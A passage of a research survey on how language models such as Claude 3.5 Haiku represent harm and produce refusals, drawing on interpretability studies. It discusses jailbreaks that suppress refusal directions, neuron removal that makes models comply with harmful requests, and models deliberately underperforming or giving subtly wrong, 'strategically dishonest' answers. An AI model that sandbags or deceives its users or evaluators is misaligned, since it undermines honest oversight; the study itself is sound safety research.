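This result counts against the simplest kind of association, in which a dangerous word triggers an apology, because refusal depended on a representation of what the user was asking the assistant to do. The joined feature could itself have a learned link to refusal, though, so the experiment doesn't rule out association altogether. The effect also required setting the feature to ten times its later natural activation, another hint that features capture only part of a mechanism.

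A follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a less disguised version of the request, which the model refused, apparently more readily than when the user asked openly. While studying that refusal, the researchers found that some of their feature visualisations were misleading because the example texts had been too narrow, which is a reason to be cautious about feature labels.

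Haiku eventually stopped answering the disguised request. Its reply began by restating the request in plain words. At that point the joined features reached roughly 80 percent of their level when the request was made openly, but the probability of starting a refusal was only about 5 percent. The model had already begun a sentence, and for most of the rest of that sentence, grammar and consistency favoured finishing it. At the sentence boundary, harmful-request features combined with features for a new sentence to make a word of contrast more likely, and the model declined to continue. Small changes to the puzzle's wording made an earlier refusal likely.

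The graph misses an important part of how this happened because it holds attention fixed. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the new-sentence features while also holding attention fixed, the model mostly dropped the word of contrast and refused directly. When they let attention change in response to the same intervention, the model kept answering. The sentence boundary therefore seems to matter largely through its effect on attention.

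The evidence does not establish that the model was correcting itself when it broke off partway, although the behavior resembles the correction test from the previous section. By the end of the sentence, the model's own text had described the request openly, and a refusal could grammatically begin there. A model that refuses whenever its harmful-request features are active and grammar permits would also break off at that point, without representing that it had made a mistake. Correction would be a better description if researchers found features that respond to the model's own mistake, or if the model left the same partial answer in place when a policy allowed it.

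### Representing harm without refusing

In the bleach and ammonia graph, recognising harm and refusing are neighbouring steps without a clear boundary. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, provide evidence that the two are different representations. They noticed that models refuse much less often without the fixed markers that follow the user's words in a chat prompt. They therefore compared the model's internal state at the last word of the instruction with its state at the last token of the whole prompt.

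The useful cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last word of the instruction, the model's internal states for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. Zhao and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

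Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so refusals alone cannot distinguish their effects. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. For a request to bake a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

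The second half of that result is ambiguous because "No" can also express refusal. In a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that a true refusal would mean declining to answer the question. The reply conceded that the refusal direction may simply promote words associated with refusing. The first half is much stronger evidence, because a push towards refusal would not explain why a model says "Certainly". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to carry information that the model can use both to refuse and to answer a question about harm.

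Models can also represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while leaving the representation of harmfulness in place, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes that representation. A detector built on Qwen2's own harmfulness representation classified 75 percent of persuasion-based jailbreaks correctly, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model made for such checks. Other attacks may also interfere with recognising harm, since *HARC* (2026) reports jailbreaks that suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts its reply. In the word puzzle lapse, Haiku also failed to recognise the harmful request, as its harmful-request features were barely active.

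Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar separation in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and major Indian languages. Models often refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in a language with less training data. In Sarvam's middle layers, the direction for harm was nearly the same in all six languages tested, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the others. The change that accompanied refusal came mostly in late layers and was almost at right angles to the harm direction.

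Sarvam's MLP layers consist of many "experts", and only a few of them process any given token. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most associated with harm in each language. The overlap between English and the Indian languages was 43 percent in the middle of the network and 3 percent in the last layer. Sarvam thus seems to recognise harm in a similar way across languages but to act on it in ways that vary much more, so recognition does well on the common-cause test and refusal does badly.

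### What fine-tuning adds

Models with only pretraining offer a more direct test of the hypothesis that fine-tuning connects harm concepts to refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 open models before and after fine-tuning. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using what each layer's attention or MLP added to the residual stream. The probes already worked on the pretrained models, and fine-tuning did not systematically improve them.

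To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into word scores before and after each MLP acted. The refusal score R compares words typical of refusing with words typical of complying:

R = log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words)

An MLP's selective contribution is then

ΔW = [R after − R before] on harmful prompts − [R after − R before] on harmless prompts

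with both brackets averaged over prompts. If an MLP raises R by 5 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless ones, ΔW is 4. This has the same form as the interaction I in the previous section.

After fine-tuning, the MLPs' selective contribution, summed over layers, rose in all 18 models, while that of attention rose in 12. The median share of the positive part supplied by the last quarter of the layers also rose, from 23 to 64 percent. To test causation, Weng and colleagues altered attention in earlier layers, which shifted the final refusal score. Restoring the later MLPs' original contributions removed much of the shift.

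In six models that write out their reasoning before answering, harmfulness was detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs pushed only weakly towards refusal until the answer was about to begin. Haiku's refusal at a sentence boundary fits this pattern of a model recognising harm well before it reaches a point where it refuses.

A probe can identify harmful requests by their vocabulary, so its success is not enough to show that a pretrained model has a concept of harm. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B by Maruyama and Pace, reports probe scores of about 0.9 near the very start of training, when a model has learned almost nothing about harm. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Maruyama and Pace reworded the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

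*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) avoids this problem by matching harmful and harmless prompts for wording and sentence structure. On these prompts, a probe of surface features scored 0.54, while a probe of an internal component of Falcon-Mamba scored 0.95. Falcon-Mamba has no attention, so attention isn't necessary for representing harm, though transformers may rely on it.

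Researchers also disagree about which parts of a transformer respond selectively to harm. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), the MLPs' contributions pointed towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, and attention accounted for most of the difference between them. This seems to contradict the findings of Weng and colleagues, but the two studies used different measures. The 2026 paper used cosine similarity, which measures a contribution's direction but not its size. Both findings would hold if an MLP's contribution pointed towards refusal on every prompt but was much larger on harmful ones.

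Pretrained models sometimes refuse, which is the greater difficulty for the wiring hypothesis. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three pretrained models refused between 16 and 48 percent of harmful requests in one test set. For each model, they searched for a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals on its own and whose removal would make the model comply. Sets of less than 1 percent of the neurons were enough. Removing them eliminated refusals on that test set. On another, it raised the success rate of harmful requests from between 33 and 48 percent to around 90 percent. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

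When only the selected neurons ran, the model refused every harmful request. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search chose neurons for producing refusals, and a test with only harmful requests can't show whether they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the removal experiments show that some connection to refusal exists before safety training. Together with the results of Weng and colleagues, they support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which fine-tuning strengthens and sharpens a link that begins to form during pretraining.

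*SafeEvo* also casts doubt on the idea that a model has a single refusal circuit. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, the resulting sets shared an average of only 26 percent of their neurons. Two random sets of that size would share about 0.4 percent, so the sets have a common core, but much of the rest is interchangeable. Such sets could act as backups for one another, which matters for the causal-use test.

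Many studies find refusal circuits by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activity to force or prevent refusal, and then tracing how the change reaches the output. The circuit that carries this change may not be the one that produces ordinary refusals. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) found that about 4 percent of the connections in Qwen2.5-7B carried nearly all the effect of steering against refusal, but they do not claim that these connections produce ordinary refusals. Their results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, show why the two circuits may differ. A small circuit again carried the effect of steering, but the steered direction accounted for less than a third of the change that ordinary instructions produced.

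Steering circuits may leave out attention, among other things. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered refusal in three models and found that holding every attention pattern fixed reduced the effect by only 8.83 percent. In Haiku, by contrast, activating the joined feature for the disguised request produced a refusal only when attention could change.

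## Wrong answers when the user states a harmful purpose

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku often answers multiple-choice questions incorrectly when the user first states a harmful purpose. The usual reply to such a question is a single letter, which leaves little room for an apology or a warning. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions that the researchers compiled, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent (62 out of 129) when they added a statement of harmful intent before each question. The base model, which has had only pretraining, still answered every question correctly with these statements added, so the effect must come from later training.

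Haiku was therefore giving wrong answers to questions it could answer. It might have been withholding the right answers deliberately, or the harmful statement might have disrupted how it normally selects an option. Anthropic calls the work preliminary and asks readers to treat it like thoughts a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The researchers traced the errors to a refusal feature that acts through attention. Ordinary attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so the researchers needed a way to explain it.

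### Tracing attention to pairs of features

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each computing its own attention pattern. A head multiplies the residual-stream vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each position it can attend to by another learned matrix to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key is that position's attention score. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so one position's weight can rise only if others fall.

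The dot product is a single number, and as Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, point out, it conceals how the two tokens interact. Kamath and colleagues recover this information by writing the vectors at both positions as sums of features and multiplying out the product. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, set out the algebra. In simplified notation, it gives

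score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ × kⱼ × wᵢⱼ + other terms

Here qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position and kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position. The weight wᵢⱼ is fixed for each pair of features in each head and can be negative. The other terms come from constant biases and whatever the features don't capture.

Contributions add up in an ordinary attribution graph, but an attention score multiplies the activations of the two features in a pair. The pair contributes nothing when the query feature is inactive, and doubling the query feature's activation doubles the key feature's effect through that pair. Each pair therefore acts as a gate that needs no threshold, with interaction I = qᵢkⱼwᵢⱼ. Every attention head contains such gates, so finding one is not evidence of a standard.

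Liu and Deng checked that these weights predict real effects. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they chose features whose weights suggested a strong influence on a head's attention. Removing one of these features typically changed the head's attention pattern about 100 times as much as removing a comparable feature that was active at the same position.

Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how Haiku answers multiple-choice questions, such as what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The original attribution graph showed only a direct edge from the letter B to the answer "B". The new analysis found a fairly small group of heads in which a "correct answer" feature on 1945 raised the attention score. Part of the increase came from a constant bias in the query, which always inclines these heads to attend to correct answers. The rest came from query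 features that are active when the model needs to give a multiple-choice answer, so these features only partly control whether the heads attend to correct answers. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on the right option and activating it on a wrong one.

A high score does not guarantee attention, because softmax compares it with the scores at all other positions. Kamath and colleagues could inspect those other scores but had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. Heads can also compensate for each other. In one experiment on names, the researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. Dozens of attention components can also affect a single edge in a graph, a related problem that Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Intrinsically Interpretable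 Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.

### Three explanations for the errors

Anthropic's researchers tested whether Haiku answered wrongly because the harmful statement changed which option the model represented as correct. They added up the activity of the "correct answer" feature over the words of each option. The harmful statement lowered the total for the right option, but that total stayed higher than the wrong option's in about 93 percent of cases.

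The feature favoured the wrong option on the remaining 9 or so of the 129 questions. Haiku gave 67 wrong answers, so the feature still favoured the right option for at least 58 of them. A change in what the model represents as correct can therefore explain only a small share of the errors. This conclusion assumes that the feature's label is accurate, and the World War II experiment provides some causal evidence that it is.

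The heads often attended to the wrong option and carried its letter forward. If a later part of the model, such as the final MLP, had reversed a correct choice, the heads should have kept attending mainly to the right option. A late reversal therefore can't be the main cause, although later layers may still have contributed.

The remaining explanation was that refusal features interfered with the heads that select answers. In those heads, the researchers found one query feature that had strong negative interactions with harm-detection features on the key side, which are active on harmful phrases. They call the query feature "refuse and redirect" because, across a broad range of text, it is active where the assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Its interaction with the "correct answer" features was negligible, so it did not appear to suppress attention to whatever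 the model represents as correct.

To judge the strength of this interaction, the researchers calculated the weights of 1,000 random pairs of features in a typical answer-selecting head. The weight between "refuse and redirect" and harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below their mean. That is unusual but not decisive. If the weights were normally distributed, about one random pair in 3,000 would be at least as negative, so a model with millions of features would have many such pairs.

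The intervention is better evidence. Pushing the "refuse and redirect" feature to negative values restored accuracy to 93 percent. The earlier 93 percent figure was instead the share of questions on which the "correct answer" feature favoured the right option before any intervention. The researchers got the same result when they changed only the feature's contribution to the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers. Because this narrower change affected only what those heads attended to, the intervention probably did not work by making Haiku more compliant in general.

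An example with invented numbers shows how the two pairs of features compete. Suppose a head divides its attention between the right and the wrong option. A query feature for needing an answer has an activation of 2, and the "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 on the right option and 1 on the wrong one. The weight for this pair is 0.5. Multiplying the two activations by the weight gives scores of 3 for the right option and 1 for the wrong one, so softmax gives the right option 88 percent of the attention.

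Now suppose the user states a harmful purpose, which raises "refuse and redirect" from 0 to 2. Harm detection activates at 3 on the right option, because the true answer would help the user more, and at 1 on the wrong one. With a weight of −0.5, this second pair lowers the right option's score by 3 and the wrong option's by 1. Both scores fall to 0, and the head divides its attention equally between the two options.

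| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention to right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Harmful purpose | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Harmful purpose, "refuse and redirect" lowered to 0 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Harmful purpose, harm detection on right option lowered to 1 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Harmful purpose, harm detection on wrong option raised to 3 | 0 | −2 | 88% |

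In the last two rows, making the right option look less harmful works exactly as well as making the wrong option look more harmful, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. In Haiku, the two interventions were not equally effective. Anthropic's researchers did not consistently undo the effect by suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option while leaving "refuse and redirect" alone, but activating the feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent. For these interventions, they also had to change earlier layers, and more of them, than for "refuse and redirect".

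The asymmetry suggests that the two-pair account is incomplete. The researchers propose that several features and layers may contribute to Haiku's assessment of harm. Suppressing one feature would leave the others in place, whereas a researcher can strengthen a single feature on the wrong option as much as necessary. The researchers also have not fully explained the interactions they found between "refuse and redirect" and the part of the model's activity that their features did not capture.

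### Deliberate withholding or interference

Haiku's score was very different from what a policy of choosing the wrong option would have produced. If Haiku had used its "correct answer" feature to identify the right option and then chosen the other, it would have scored about 7 percent. With perfect knowledge of the answers, it would have scored zero.

Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who feign ignorance. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering during forensic psychiatric examinations* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. In each of more than ten trials, Tsuji showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time. Someone guessing would get ten out of ten wrong only about 0.1 percent of the time, so he must have known which set was worth more.

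Haiku's score of 62, by contrast, is consistent with guessing. Guessing on 129 two-option questions would give an average of 64.5 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. Only a score of 54 or lower would have been significantly below chance at the usual 5 percent level.

However, a score near chance does not rule out a deliberate policy. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report from earlier studies that about 40 percent of people told to feign an impairment choose wrong answers. Another 45 to 50 percent mix right and wrong answers, which puts their scores near chance, because they suspect that too many wrong answers would give them away.

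A simpler reason for a model to score near chance would be to withhold information. If Haiku always chose the wrong one of two options, a user who realised this could pick the other and learn as much as from an honest answer. The user would learn nothing from an unpredictable answer, so a model trying to keep information from a dangerous user would do better at 50 percent accuracy than at zero.

Language models can also score near chance because they carry out a policy badly. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options, where guessing would give 10 percent. None scored significantly below chance in any of the four subjects. Two largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, answered E or F more than half the time, regardless of which option was right. This raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points on physics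 questions whose right answer was E. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the two models that had largely ignored the instruction, scored only 2.4 percent in economics when told instead to pick the least likely option. A model that can avoid right answers may therefore still not do so when told to underperform.

Haiku would also have scored 48.1 percent if it had deliberately chosen the wrong option on 67 questions and answered the other 62 honestly. The attention patterns make this less likely, because a model that had settled on the wrong option should attend to it strongly. Anthropic's researchers instead found that the two options tended to receive similar attention, with the wrong one often slightly ahead, as would be expected if two opposing influences nearly cancelled out.

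The internal evidence counts more strongly than the score against a policy of avoiding correct answers. Such a policy would need to use the model's representation of which option is correct, most obviously through a negative interaction between the "refuse and redirect" and "correct answer" features. The researchers looked for this interaction and found almost none. The policy also would not explain why Haiku returned to right answers when the wrong ones looked more harmful. Both results fit a mechanism that steers attention away from whatever the model represents as harmful.

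This mechanism could still depend on correctness indirectly. Earlier layers might combine the user's purpose with the right answer and represent that answer as the more dangerous option. The harm-detection features would then carry information about correctness to the heads, even though the "correct answer" features played no direct part in the suppression. Researchers could look for this by tracing what makes harm detection more active on one option than on the other.

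A later test suggests that the behavior varies widely between models. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers put similar statements of harmful intent before biology and chemistry questions and gave them to Qwen3.6-27B. In one example, the user asks for help with a deadly weapon and then asks which solvents have a flash point above −4°C. The researchers first established Qwen's usual answer to each question, then sampled five answers after the harmful statement. At least four of the five differed from the usual answer in 73 cases and matched it in 3,983. In its reasoning, Qwen often recognised that it should refuse but answered truthfully anyway.

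They call the 73 cases "harm-pressure lies", but the label means only that the answer changed, which interference could also cause. The selection rule requires at least four of five samples to agree, so it also excludes most cases in which a harmful statement makes the answer unpredictable. If Qwen chose at random between its usual answer and another, it would fail this test about 62 percent of the time. But if such cases were common, about half of the answers that passed would have changed, and the overwhelming majority did not.

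Other models do seem to give wrong answers to harmful requests as a strategy. According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, some reply with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors that make it useless.

### Interference in the service of a policy

Even if Haiku's errors come from interference, that interference might be part of a general policy for handling harmful requests. The "refuse and redirect" feature is normally active when the assistant declines a request and offers something safer. In a two-option question, the only alternative to the right answer is the wrong one, so the mechanism that usually produces a safer offer in conversation could produce a wrong answer.

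Anthropic's researchers searched for other features that interact negatively with "refuse and redirect" in the answer-selecting heads, and found one that was active when users listed medical symptoms. If a user describes symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, Haiku typically declines and recommends a doctor. By default it does not attend to the words describing the symptoms, which makes sense if it is going to refer the user to a doctor. The researchers attribute this lack of attention at least partly to similar interactions.

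They found a similar pattern when a user asked for help with fraud, such as writing a fake invoice. Haiku instead offered a related task it could help with, creating a template for a legitimate business invoice. If the same feature reduces attention to symptoms, fraudulent requests and dangerous answers, it is the kind of shared cause that Evans and Davies looked for, and the wrong letters are one of its less useful effects.

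The support for this is still limited. The researchers found the medical feature by searching for negative interactions, so its interaction with "refuse and redirect" does not independently confirm the pattern. They also report no accuracy figures for medical or fraudulent requests comparable to those for the 129 questions. The base model's perfect score shows that later training matters, but the researchers leave open whether that training created the mechanism or extended one already in the base model to new situations.

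Adding a third option, such as safety advice, would help separate these readings. If Haiku has a general policy of redirecting, it should choose the safety advice when the user states a harmful purpose and the right answer otherwise. If the stated purpose only disrupts how Haiku selects an answer, it should sometimes choose the wrong answer even when safety advice is available.

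## Declining to answer about unknown names or in an assigned role

Claude 3.5 Haiku has no information about anyone called Michael Batkin, but whether its output reflects this depends on the prompt's format. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. When they asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of such a person.

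Pretraining encourages the guess. A sentence that starts this way usually ends with a sport, so naming one is a good prediction. Fine-tuning then trains the assistant to decline when it doesn't have the answer. To apply this norm, a model needs information about itself that the prompt does not supply, namely whether it has the answer.

### A refusal that is on by default

The attribution graph suggests that Haiku declines by default and answers when it detects that it has the relevant knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph from the first word of the apology. Features for sport promote naming a sport, but a parallel path centred on "can't answer" features outweighs them. These features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. Assistant features activate this group directly, so it appears to be on by default in any conversation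 with the assistant. "Unknown name" features also activate it. They receive input from the words of the name and from a general feature for first names, so they too seem to be on until something suppresses them.

When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. Each "can't answer" feature was either weaker than it was for Batkin or completely inactive, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

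The interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. These features evidently suppress the refusal without supplying an answer. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

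However, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. A simplified circuit with invented numbers shows one possible reason. Suppose the "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 3, the assistant features add 4 to its input, the "unknown name" features add 2, and the "known entity" features subtract 6.

| Prompt | Input to "can't answer" | Result |
|---|---|---|
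| Batkin, bare text | 2 | Guesses |
| Batkin, asked of the assistant | 4 + 2 = 6 | Declines |
| Batkin, "known entity" activated | 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 | Guesses |
| Jordan, asked of the assistant | 4 − 6 = −2 | Answers |
| Jordan, "unknown name" activated | 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 | Answers |
| Jordan, "known entity" suppressed | 4 | Declines |

In this circuit, "unknown name" features cannot overcome the inhibition from "known entity" features. When the assistant features are inactive, there is no refusal for the "known entity" features to switch off. Lindsey and colleagues did not expect the "unknown name" features to fail, and their successful interventions needed strengths far above the features' activity on the original prompts. They conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

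### Evidence from other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in Gemma 2 models. They asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active on names like "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

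Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent details about a nonexistent player. The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, but the features affected refusal in the chat model, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name in heads that normally retrieve facts about it, an effect that an ordinary attribution graph would miss.

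A later test of the same two features raises a concern about high intervention strengths. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering and raised the share of unknown-entity questions that Gemma 2 2B declined from 33 to 79 percent. When they then set the unknown-entity feature, at the name only, to a value near the top of its natural range, the model declined 1.5 percentage points more often, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Setting the feature at the same place to a value higher than any seen on unedited prompts raised the rate by 12 points.

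Che and Li also copied natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. They measured the result as a fraction of the ordinary difference between the two:

fraction transferred = (rate after copying − rate before) / (rate for unknown − rate for known)

Gemma declined questions about unknown entities 27.7 points more often than questions about known ones. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into questions about known entities raised refusals by only about 3.4 points, or 12 percent of that difference. The known-entity feature transferred 5 percent. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The method can detect an effect, since setting a separate refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals of instructions by 29 points.

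These results concern single features in a small model, while Lindsey and colleagues steered groups of features in Haiku, and a group may carry information that a single feature does not. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li computed a direction from the average difference between known and unknown entities. Copying the direction's natural values transferred 89 percent of the difference in refusals, but removing the direction eliminated only 7 percent, perhaps because other components compensated. Still, Haiku's circuit also responded only to strong interventions, which show that its features can control refusal but not how much the model relies on them when nobody intervenes.

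Refusing by default also does not seem universal among assistants. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much higher ten open models scored the likeliest first word of an answer than the likeliest first word of an abstention. This margin shifted towards answering over roughly the first 80 percent of the layers. Components that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the shift, so the models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. These questions had no definite answer or lacked a necessary piece of text, so models may handle them differently from unfamiliar names. Still, abstention in these models has to overcome a tendency to answer, whereas Haiku refuses by default unless it recognises the name.

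A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeated the Batkin prompt on a base model and found no default refusal; the model's top guess was golf, at 12.1 percent. This fits the idea that fine-tuning supplies the default refusal. In the same post, copying thousands of Jordan's features onto Batkin made "basketball" the top guess, but this is weak evidence for a recognition gate, since those features presumably included Jordan's link to basketball.

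Defaults that contrary evidence switches off also appear outside questions of knowledge. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an example in which a model is asked whether it detects a concept that researchers have injected into its activity. The model answers "No" by default, and features that carry evidence of the injection suppress that answer.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

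Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku apologised and declined to name one.

None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson, and activating them made Haiku give a made-up answer. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too. Recognising the name apparently switched off the refusal even though Haiku did not have the answer.

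This suggests that the circuit tracks familiarity, but one error can't establish that, because the "known answer" features might instead track knowledge unreliably. A better test would keep the name and change the question. If the features track familiarity, they should be active both when a user asks which sport Jordan plays and when the user asks for the name of Jordan's first dentist. If they track knowledge, they should be active only for the question about sport.

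Ferrando and colleagues selected features that separate names about which a model knows at least two facts from names about which it seems to know none. Features selected this way may not track whether the model knows the particular fact a user wants.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied the same difficulty by dividing wrong answers into two kinds. They blocked attention from a name to the last word of the prompt and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer came from something the model associated with the name. For example, a model might give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because the two names often appear together. Inside the model, these associated errors looked much like correct answers, while errors with little connection to the name looked different. When the researchers trained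 models to decline while still giving their correct answers, the models learned to decline 82 percent of the questions that led to unconnected errors but only 33 percent of those that led to associated errors. Haiku's answer about Karpathy seems to be an associated error, which would make it harder to prevent.

A model can recognize a name but know little about the person. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Even the smallest model's internal activity distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. But when all five sampled answers had to be correct, the models, from smallest to largest, succeeded on only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes. Some failures came from answers that were cut short, but under a more lenient standard the counts were still only 6, 16, 24 and 33.

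Models have some more specific information about what they know. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in a Gemma chat model that predicted wrong answers with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions that distinguish facts a model is about to recall correctly from those it is about to get wrong. A model could use such information to decide whether to answer, which would be a stricter test than recognizing a name. The Karpathy error suggests that Haiku's circuit does not use this information or gives it too little weight.

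Whether a model declines also depends on what it has learned to do with a familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers from the Polish models about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged reply. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models whose knowledge seems about equal. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8 percent of the entities correctly, but Llama gave made-up answers 30 percent of the time and Gemma 58.67 percent, because Llama declined much more often.

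In a model that has learned to decline, a representation of familiarity can strongly affect refusal. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, added a familiarity direction to one layer of Gemma-4-12B. Pushing towards unfamiliarity raised the model's refusal rate for famous names from 24 to 100 percent, and pushing the other way lowered the rate for unknown names from 73 percent to zero. But a direction that detects unfamiliar names need not control refusal. In the four models covered by *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the direction that identified fake entities had little effect on the models' behaviour.

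### Declining in the role of a preschool student

Haiku can also say it doesn't know something when it does. In an informal update from August 2025, Anthropic describes giving Haiku a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told it to be a preschool student and answer directly. When asked for the square root of 27, Haiku replied that it didn't know, called this a big math problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered 3√3 when it had no system prompt or was told to be a graduate student.

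In the attribution graph, "preschool student" activates features for preschool-age children, although the prompt mentions neither an age nor the word "child". These features activate others for role-playing as a child. Some of the role-play features are active on examples of children speaking, and others on examples of the assistant playing a role it has been given. The role-play features strengthen the response "I don't know".

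Anthropic's researcher tested one of the role-play features on another question. When asked its age, Haiku normally replied that it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic. With the feature strengthened throughout the prompt ("3x steering"), it replied that it was five years old. The feature can therefore produce the role without any instruction, but this experiment does not test whether the role leads the model to answer "I don't know".

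A feature labelled "cannot easily be solved" also contributes to the refusal. Comparing roles and questions shows how the two influences combine.

| Role | Square root of | "Cannot easily be solved" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool student | 27 | Active | Doesn't know |
| Graduate student | 27 | Active | Gives the answer |
| Preschool student | 25 | Inactive | Gives the answer |
| Preschool student | 25 | Activated by the researcher | More likely to decline |

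Neither the role nor the difficulty alone was enough to make Haiku decline, which resembles an AND gate. The last row is evidence that the difficulty feature is one cause of Haiku declining.

The comparison between the graduate and the preschool student works like a swap test, because the question and the model's ability to answer it stay the same while the norm for a fitting reply changes. The assistant should answer if it knows the answer, while someone playing a child should say what the child would say. "I don't know" is accurate when the assistant says it about Batkin. When Haiku says it about the square root of 27 while playing the child, it is false as a report of what Haiku can calculate, but it suits the role.

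The reply about 25 counts against the idea that Haiku applies a standard for what preschool children know. Few preschoolers could find the square root of 25, so a model applying such a standard should decline that question too. The "cannot easily be solved" feature is also active for the graduate student, which suggests that it represents how hard a problem is in general, not how hard it is for a small child. Haiku may have learned only to answer "I don't know" when a child's role is combined with a hard problem.

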